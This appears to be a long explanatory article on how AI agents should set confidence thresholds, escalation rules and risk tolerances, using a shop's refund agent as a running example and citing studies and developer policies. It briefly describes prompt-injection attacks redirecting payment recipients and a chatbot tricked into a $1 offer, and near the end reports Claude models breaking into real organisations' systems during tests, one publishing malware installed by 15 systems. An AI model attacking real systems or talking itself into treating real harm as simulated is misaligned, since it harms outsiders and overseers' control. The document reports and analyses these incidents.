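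These figures count only claims that score above the threshold. If half of all claims score above it, the shop has to review about 600 claims to certify a 1 per cent cap. A single error raises the requirement from 299 refunds to 473.

An agent's true error rate also has to be well below the cap for it to pass reliably. An agent with a true error rate of 0.5 per cent, half the cap, has only a 22 per cent chance of handling 299 refunds without an error. A shop that wants a low cap should therefore plan to review far more refunds than the minimum.

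### What happens without a bound

In *Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models*, Messoudi and Mansar (2026) tested how often simpler ways of choosing a threshold break the cap. They used models that return a score instead of text, along with some conventional classifiers, to make yes-or-no decisions such as whether to allow a prompt or whether to discard a document. No human was available, so doubtful cases received the cautious action, such as blocking the prompt. The cap limited the share of allowed prompts that were harmful, or of discarded documents that were relevant.

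The 282 settings combine 47 pairs of model and dataset with six caps from 5 to 50 per cent. The table covers the settings in which each method produced a measurable error rate.

| How the threshold was chosen | Settings | Over the cap | Average excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat the score as a probability | 250 | 42.0% | 7.1 points |
| Use the observed error rate | 209 | 51.7% | 1.2 points |
| Learn then Test, 90% confidence | 153 | 7.8% | 0.1 points |

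Treating scores as probabilities caused the largest failures, including one error rate 73 percentage points above a 5 per cent cap. It could also be too cautious. With a 15 per cent cap on one dataset, the model Jev allowed 69 per cent of harmless prompts when its scores were treated as probabilities. With Learn then Test, it allowed 97 per cent and still stayed within the cap.

Using the observed error rate led to smaller but more frequent failures. This method picks the most permissive threshold that appears to meet the cap, so the true error rate is about as likely to be above the cap as below it. Learn then Test avoided most failures, partly because it often selected no threshold. At a 5 per cent cap, it certified a threshold for only 10 of the 47 pairs.

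Brom and Weigang (2026), in *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, repeated the comparison on Jev and an open model called Laya, with thousands of calibration samples for each of 190 combinations of model, data and target. Thresholds based on the observed error rate missed the target in clearly more than 5 per cent of samples in 147 combinations, while thresholds set by Learn then Test did so in none.

The extra safety requires more human reviews. In one test with a 99 per cent accuracy target, a rule closely related to Learn then Test needed about 14 extra reviews per error avoided with a fine-tuned Laya, and 78 to 92 with Jev. A $40 mistake costs the shop as much as 20 reviews at $2 each, so the stricter rule would be worth using with Laya but not with Jev.

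### Using costs instead of a cap

The shop can use the same 600 claims to minimise cost. Lowering the threshold from 0.95 to 0.9 adds 100 refunds, and the six wrong ones cost $240. Sending all 100 claims to employees would cost $200, so the shop should stay at 0.95, although its cap would allow 0.85.

In *LLM Performance Predictors*, Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026) used costs to set escalation thresholds for language models that moderate online content. They trained a small statistical model to predict whether each decision was correct, using the language model's output probabilities, its stated confidence, and whether it had reported missing evidence or an unclear policy. A human reviewed decisions that scored below the threshold. They estimated that a review cost 0.64 times as much as a missed error.

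For GPT-4o mini on about 900 decisions about text, the reported cost fell from $132 with the best simple confidence measure to $38 with the trained model, and reviews fell from 331 to 148. The drop in reviews is real, but the cost figures are misleading because the formula charges for every missed error and also subtracts the same amount for every error caught. Elkan warned about this double counting.

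The published accuracy scores imply that reviewers caught about 105 of 150 errors with the trained model and 117 with the simple measure. If each missed error counts as a loss of 1 and each review as a loss of 0.64, the total losses are 140 and 245, compared with 150 for accepting every decision. The trained model was therefore much better at choosing what to review, but it reduced the total loss by only about 7 per cent compared with no reviews. At these values, a decision is worth escalating only if it is more than 64 per cent likely to be wrong. The double counting lowers that threshold to 32 per cent, which sends too many cases to reviewers.

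The benefits also depended on the model and the task. On a harder set of videos, the trained model did not reduce the reported cost for three of the nine language models.

### Thresholds that rise with severity

One threshold rarely suits everything an agent can do. *Toward a Science of Intent* (Armesto and Kolb, 2026) proposes giving an agent a "delegation envelope", the set of actions it may take without asking. An action falls inside the envelope if the agent is sure enough that it has understood the task, used acceptable evidence and followed a permitted method, and that it has the authority to act. More severe actions require a higher probability.

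In the main example, an agent rebooks an employee's trip after a meeting moves. The agent may act alone if the flight is domestic, the cabin is the same and the fare rises by no more than $200. If the increase is close to the limit, it asks first. It must get approval before changing an international trip. Ordinary code can check most of these conditions exactly, without a score from the model.

Armesto and Kolb ran no experiments and don't say how quickly the threshold should rise, but it can be calculated from the escalation rule. If asking an employee costs $2 and a wrong refund costs the price of the item, the threshold is 0.8 for $10 socks, 0.95 for a $40 shirt and 0.99 for a $200 coat.

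That calculation assumes that asking has the same downside in every case. A security agent that finds a compromised computer may do more harm by waiting for permission to disconnect it than by disconnecting a healthy one. In that case, a higher threshold for severe actions is wrong, because severity has also made delay more harmful.

The envelope also needs rules for sequences of actions, because checking each action separately can miss a prohibited combination. For example, a company may allow someone to draft a payment or approve one, but not to do both for the same payment.

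### Committees of agents

Several agents can also vote on an action, with code counting the approvals. The number of approvals required then acts as the threshold. Suppose each of five independent agents approves 80 per cent of valid claims and 25 per cent of invalid ones. On 100 valid and 100 invalid claims, the shop's errors would cost on average:

| Approvals required | Cost of wrong refusals | Cost of wrong refunds | Total |
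|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | $58 | $414 | $472 |
| 4 of 5 | $263 | $63 | $325 |
| 5 of 5 | $672 | $4 | $676 |

A simple majority is too lenient because wrong refunds are the more expensive error, while unanimity rejects too many valid claims.

Real agents are not independent, because they tend to make mistakes on the same cases. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, measured this with 174,384 votes from 28 models on four tasks, including fact checking and code review. They model each agent's judgement as partly shared and partly its own, with a correlation ρ between agents. If each agent is right with probability p, which must be above one half, the error rate of a very large majority vote approaches

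Φ(−Φ⁻¹(p) / √ρ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With independent agents the error rate would approach zero. For open models from different families, the average correlation was about 0.6. At that level, adding more agents that are each right 80 per cent of the time can reduce the error rate from 20 per cent to about 14, but no further. Asking the same model several times helped even less, since its errors were almost perfectly correlated.

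Li and Hai then used half of the test items to choose how many approvals to require and the other half to measure the results. On their scale, a simple majority had an average loss of 60.25. Choosing the number based on the loss from each type of error, while treating the agents as independent, reduced the average to 52.50. Also allowing for correlation reduced it to 50.77. Most of the improvement therefore came from accounting for these losses, which a deployer can do without measuring correlations. But when agents' errors are more correlated on bad cases than on good ones, unanimous approval can be weaker evidence than it appears.

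### Rare and serious cases

A cap on the error rate across all actions can hide a high rate in a small but dangerous group of them. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (Rahman, Rahman et al., 2026) studies attacks in which hidden text tricks an agent into changing part of an action, such as the account that receives a payment. Fields that specify a recipient or other target made up about 12 per cent of all fields in the paper's tests. If every violation fell in those fields, a 1 per cent cap across all fields would allow a violation rate of about 8 per cent in them.

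Rahman and colleagues set a separate threshold for each type of field, using conformal risk control. With n examples, the lowest limit the method can certify is 1/(n + 1), so a 1 per cent limit needs at least 99 examples. They had enough examples of target fields, but no calibration set had more than 22 fields containing passwords or other credentials. They had to pool these with other high-risk fields, so there is no separate guarantee for credentials.

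Brom and Weigang had the same problem when they divided 1,000 calibration cases among 59 types of request, leaving about 17 for each. With so few cases, a rule with a confidence bound could not allow any automatic decisions at a 99 per cent target. If the shop receives only three $5,000 refund claims a year, it should send them all to an employee.

### When the cases change

If invalid claims become more common, a score that used to be accurate becomes too high. Suppose the agent was calibrated when 70 per cent of claims were valid, and only 50 per cent are now. Flores and colleagues describe the standard correction, which converts the score to odds and multiplies them by the ratio of the new odds of a valid claim to the old odds, here 3/7. A claim scored 0.96 then has about a 0.91 probability of being valid, and the shop has to raise its threshold from 0.95 to 0.978 to keep the same standard.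 This works only if valid and invalid claims each look the same as before. If fraudsters have learned to write more convincing claims, the shop needs new reviewed cases.

Small changes can break a certified cap. When Brom and Weigang calibrated Jev on English requests with a 95 per cent accuracy target, it met the target in only 8 of 51 other languages. Ordinary typing errors made the fine-tuned Laya miss the same target in 11 of 12 tests. In another test, Laya's accuracy fell from 97.5 to 96.5 per cent on new items from the same collection. After that drop, it missed a 99 per cent target in 30 per cent of calibration samples, even with Learn then Test.

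Resetting the threshold at regular intervals helped when performance declined. To do this, the shop needs to audit a random sample of the refunds it pays automatically, because the escalated claims that employees already see don't show how often the agent wrongly pays the others.

### Poor scores and unfamiliar actions

On one moderation dataset, Messoudi and Mansar found that the model Span-01 ranked harmful prompts above harmless ones only 56.5 per cent of the time, barely better than chance. Learn then Test could not certify any threshold for it at a 15 per cent cap.

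A better score can solve this. At the same cap, a small open model called Kev had a certified threshold on only one of six datasets. After 37 minutes of training on about 10,000 examples, it had a certified threshold on all six. When the threshold comes from data, ranking matters more than calibration. On a dataset of programming questions, training made Kev's probabilities less accurate but its ranking much better, and only the trained version had a certified threshold.

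Actions with few precedents are the hardest to control this way. A shop can collect hundreds of refund claims, but an agent that negotiates with couriers or rewrites the shop's website may never do quite the same thing twice. Grouping actions by what they could damage, as Rahman and colleagues do with recipients and credentials, makes some of them comparable. For the rest, the shop can't base a threshold on reviewed cases, so it has to restrict what the agent can do or have a person approve each action.

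## Whose costs count, and what to do when none are stated

All the methods so far assume that the shop has stated its costs and that no other costs matter. In law, legislatures and courts set the standard of proof in advance, so neither side in a dispute chooses it. A deployer, by contrast, sets the threshold for disputes to which it is a party, and other people may bear the consequences of the errors.

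A wrong refusal costs the shop $10, but it also leaves the customer without the $40 the shop owed. The table shows how the thresholds change with the losses the agent counts. The table leaves out what a claimant gains from an undeserved refund, as a court would.

| Losses counted | Wrong refund | Wrong refusal | Threshold for refunding, with no employee available | Refuse without asking below, if an employee costs $2 |
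|---|---|---|---|---|
| The shop's | $40 | $10 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| The shop's, if one in ten wrongly refused customers later recovers the $40 | $40 | $14 | 0.74 | 0.14 |
| The shop's and the customer's | $40 | $50 | 0.44 | 0.04 |

In the earlier week of 100 claims, thirty were each 75 per cent likely to be valid. A civil court would find for all thirty customers, but the shop's agent refuses them all. The refusals save the shop an average of $75 and cost customers with valid claims about $900.

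Legal liability narrows the gap, but only as far as customers pursue their claims. Competition may narrow it too. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public description of how the company wants its models to behave, gives businesses that build on those models broad latitude. OpenAI expects businesses that restrict their users too much to lose out in an open market. Competition protects shoppers who can go elsewhere, but not someone whom an agent wrongly reports for fraud.

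### What agents owe principals and outsiders

Under agency law, which governs people who act on behalf of others, a human agent may do what they reasonably believe the principal wants. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) notes that agents must follow their principal's instructions but sometimes have a duty to ask for clarification. The law also limits when they can delegate to sub-agents.

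Under the common law, an agent who wrongs a third party is generally liable even if the principal ordered it, and employers are usually liable for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work. An AI system is not a legal person and cannot be held liable itself, so liability has to fall on the people and companies behind it.

Courts are still working out when a company must honour what its chatbot promises. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) describes two early cases. A Canadian tribunal made Air Canada honour a refund that its chatbot had promised against company policy, because the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. In the other case, a user tricked a car dealership's chatbot into offering a car for $1, and the dealership did not have to honour the offer.

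Kolt and colleagues survey proposals to build legal rules into AI systems, an approach they call legal alignment. An agent would follow the rules that apply to a person in its position, even where the law doesn't cover software. It could also borrow the duty to seek clarification, the limits on sub-agents, and the duty of loyalty that trustees and other fiduciaries owe. The main argument for this approach is legitimacy, because democratic legislatures make law through public and accountable procedures, while AI companies write their models' rules with little outside scrutiny.

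Loyalty alone would not help the shop's customers. A loyal agent acts strictly in its principal's interests while avoiding wrongdoing, so it would keep the shop's threshold of 0.8 unless some other rule forbade it. The law may require the shop to pay valid claims, but that requirement doesn't specify how sure the agent must be before refusing one. Kolt and colleagues list the required level of assurance and which country's law applies among the choices designers still have to make. They present legal alignment as a minimum that other approaches should supplement.

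### Attitudes to risk

Even when everyone agrees on the costs, an agent that minimises expected cost is choosing risk neutrality for its principal. It treats a certain loss of $10 as equivalent to a 1 per cent chance of losing $1,000, but many people would rather lose the $10. Clatterbuck and colleagues describe experiments by Charles Holt and Susan Laury in which 56 to 81 per cent of participants were risk-averse, depending on the condition, and 13 to 29 per cent were risk-neutral. Another study offered farmers in India lotteries with prizes that sometimes exceeded a month's income, and nearly all of the farmers were somewhat risk-averse.

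Clatterbuck and colleagues argue that an agent needs to know its user's attitude to risk as well as its user's values. Whether the agent should copy that attitude depends on its role. An agent acting as the user's proxy should choose as the user would. An off-the-shelf tool has settings that its developer chose and tested, and the user decides whether to use it.

Suppose an agent is booking a flight for a meeting. A fixed ticket costs $300 and a flexible one costs $400. There is a 20 per cent chance that the meeting will move, and a traveller with the fixed ticket would then have to buy another for $450. The fixed ticket therefore costs $300 + 0.2 × $450 = $390 on average, so a tool that minimises expected cost buys it. But a traveller who would pay $10 more on average to avoid the risk of a $750 bill prefers the flexible ticket, and a proxy for that traveller should buy it.

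The philosopher Lara Buchak's theory of risk-weighted expected utility expresses this preference as a formula. For a choice with two possible outcomes, it starts from the worse one and adds the improvement that the better one would bring, weighted by a function r of its probability:

value = worse outcome + r(p) × (better outcome − worse outcome)

For the fixed ticket this is −750 + r(0.8) × 450. If r(p) = p, the value is −390, the ordinary expected cost. If r(p) = p², which describes someone who gives extra weight to the worse outcome, the value is −462, so the flexible ticket at −400 is better.

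The same weighting would raise the refund threshold from 0.8 to about 0.87. Someone who inferred the shop's cost ratio from decisions at that threshold would get 6.6, although the shop considers a wrong refund only four times as bad. But a shop that handles thousands of $40 claims has little reason to be so cautious, because its losses average out. Attitudes to risk matter more in rare, large decisions.

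Which model is right depends partly on why people care about risk. Suppose a financial adviser gambles a cautious client's savings and wins. If the client is cautious only as a way of getting money, they have lost nothing. If they also object to the risk itself, the adviser has done something they did not want, even though the gamble paid off. Clatterbuck and colleagues think copying the user's attitude to risk is most plausible for an agent that represents the user, for example by sending emails and arranging meetings. They find the answer less clear for tools.

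Copying a user's attitude to risk can also serve them badly. Someone who makes the safe choice in every retirement investment is likely to end up with much less money. For such decisions, Clatterbuck and colleagues point to the menus that investment firms offer. In one example based on returns from 1970 to 2014, a conservative portfolio earned 8.1 per cent a year with a maximum loss of 14 per cent, and an aggressive one earned 10 per cent with a maximum loss of 44.4 per cent. A user can choose between these without describing their attitude to risk, which is hard to measure because different methods give inconsistent results. A few labelled settings therefore seem more practical for most agents than copying each user.

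Neither model lets users impose any risk they want on other people. A self-driving car should not copy an owner who likes to cut across lanes of traffic.

### Ask, use a default or infer

Often the principal has not stated any costs. Developers can train models to notice that a cost is missing, but the agent still has to decide what to do. If it proceeds anyway, the tradeoff depends on which model the deployer happened to choose.

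Asking the principal is usually worthwhile when the answer will apply to many cases, whereas escalating a single case settles only that case. If the refund agent assumed that both errors were equally bad, its mistakes in the week of 100 claims would cost $550 instead of $475. Asking the manager would save money within a week if it took less than $75 of their time.

The agent can also decide some claims without knowing the exact cost ratio. If it knows only that a wrong refund is between one and nine times as bad as a wrong refusal, the threshold for refunding lies between 0.5 and 0.9. It can refund claims whose probability of being valid is above 0.9, refuse those below 0.5, and ask about the tradeoff only when a claim falls in between.

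OpenAI warned in the 2025 *Model Spec* that users who have to confirm trivial actions may start approving everything automatically. It told models to agree with the user in advance on which goals to pursue, which side effects are acceptable and when to pause. In one example, a user asks the model to arrange a business trip to London, and the model proposes bookings and a $4,000 budget before it starts. Judging a proposed budget is easier than stating a tolerance from scratch, since someone who has never thought about a spending limit can still tell whether $4,000 is too high.

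If the principal is unavailable, the agent can use a cautious default. Buchak argues that anyone deciding for a person whose attitude to risk is unknown should adopt the most risk-averse attitude that is still reasonable. Under the 2025 *Model Spec*, a model should similarly minimise "expected irreversible costs" when a user's goals are unclear. The U.S. Supreme Court also gave extra weight to permanent losses in *Santosky*. An agent asked to delete old promotional emails can offer to archive them instead, which requires less certainty because a mistake would do less damage.

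Whether an action is cautious depends on whose losses the agent considers. Refusing a doubtful refund protects the shop but may deny an honest customer money they are owed. Doing nothing can also be the dangerous choice, as when a security agent delays disconnecting a compromised computer. A default therefore has to specify which error it guards against. Developers should also publish it so deployers can change it if it does not suit them.

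The third option is to infer the costs from context, such as past decisions or the kind of business. OpenAI told models in 2025 to assume that users want roughly what an average, reasonable person would want. Inferring the costs avoids many needless questions, but the principal may never learn what the agent assumed. Past decisions are also a poor guide to outsiders' losses, because the shop's records show what it paid out but may contain little about customers who gave up after a wrong refusal.

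The options work best together. An agent can use context to narrow the range of plausible costs, act when every cost in that range leads to the same decision, and ask when they lead to different ones. While it waits for an answer, it can take steps that are easy to undo.

### Developers' rules for their models

OpenAI replaced the 2025 text on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgement in situations their instructions do not address. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), under the new version models should account for the foreseeable consequences of their actions and attend to the circumstances of the people affected. These are reasons to count outsiders' losses, but they do not settle how much weight those losses should get.

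When instructions conflict, OpenAI ranks them by who gave them. Its own rules come first, then those of the business that built the application, then the user's. So if the shop tells its agent that wrong refunds are worse than wrong refusals and a customer disagrees, the agent should follow the shop, even though the customer would lose money if a refund were wrongly refused. In the 2025 version of OpenAI's rules, the model was to do nothing if two of the highest-level rules conflicted, though doing nothing can also cause harm.

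Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, reports that OpenAI also moved its section on controlling side effects from the highest level, which nobody can override, to one that users can explicitly override. Under the 2025 version of this section, models were to prefer actions that disrupt non-users as little as possible. The practical effect may be small, because users could already authorise more side effects and other fixed rules still apply. But non-users have no say when a user waives a rule that protects them.

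Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's rules with Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, which emphasizes character and virtue more. Kolt and colleagues note that the original constitution gave little guidance on conflicts between its values, which Anthropic tried to fix in its 2026 revision. Relying on character may help a model respond to harms that no rule covers, but it probably makes the model's tradeoffs harder for a deployer to predict.

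### Acting as if nobody could be harmed

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. According to their prompts, the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. A model that mistook the internet for a simulation could harm people who had no part in the test.

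Suppose harming an outsider is 1,000 times as bad as needlessly abandoning an exercise. By the threshold formula, a model should continue only if it puts the probability that its surroundings are simulated above 1,000/1,001, or about 99.9 per cent. A model that gives outsiders' losses no weight would continue whatever that probability was.

In July, Anthropic described the first three incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models had repeatedly called their surroundings simulated. It now thinks the models' reasoning was biased towards concluding that they were in a simulation. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public repository, and 15 systems installed it. Separate copies of the model were much more likely to recognise a real system when Anthropic showed them individual pieces of the same evidence. The model may have read the evidence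 in a way that supported what it was already doing, as with jurors' coherence shifts.

A better probability estimate might not have been enough to change what Mythos 5 did. When Anthropic edited the record to make it clearer that the surroundings were real, the model became more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but its actions did not change meaningfully. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. This suggests that possible harm to outsiders had too little influence on its decisions.

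Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, recognised that its target was a real company but wrongly assumed that the exercise covered it. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often.

An OpenAI rule, as quoted by Mowshowitz, requires models to treat side effects as real "unless explicitly instructed otherwise", even when there are signs of a simulation, so they do not have to estimate whether their surroundings are real. The rule might not have prevented these incidents, though, because a model could have taken the statement that it had no internet access as such an instruction. The prompts also did not specify which systems the models could attack. A clear list would have addressed Opus 4.7's mistake more directly.

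Anthropic later recreated one of the tests in a simulation. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, compared with about 30 per cent for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models took harmful actions only after stating that their surroundings were simulated. That was true this time, so the 30 per cent figure may not predict what they would do on the real internet.

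### Developers' own risk tolerances

AI companies have also been vague about the errors they would accept themselves. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed twelve companies' policies for managing catastrophic risks. All twelve scored below 25 per cent for defining a risk tolerance, and only Meta, OpenAI and xAI scored above 10 per cent.

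Most of the companies described the outcomes they wanted to prevent, and some gave figures. For example, xAI set a threshold for misuse at more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage from certain kinds of attack. But no company said what probability it would accept for a harm of a given severity. The expected cost of $1 billion in damage is $10 million a year if the annual chance is 1 per cent, and $1,000 a year if it is one in a million. Without a stated probability, outsiders can't tell which of these risks a company would tolerate.

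Anthropic and OpenAI also included clauses that let them judge their safeguards partly by what competitors do, so the risk they accept could rise if a rival took fewer precautions. None of the companies documented how it set its risk tolerance, and almost all scored zero for seeking outside guidance on it, although the public would bear much of the harm from a catastrophe.

Stelling and colleagues took their criteria from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, which have had decades to develop these practices. They assessed published commitments, so a company with careful internal procedures could still score badly. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy they had assessed.
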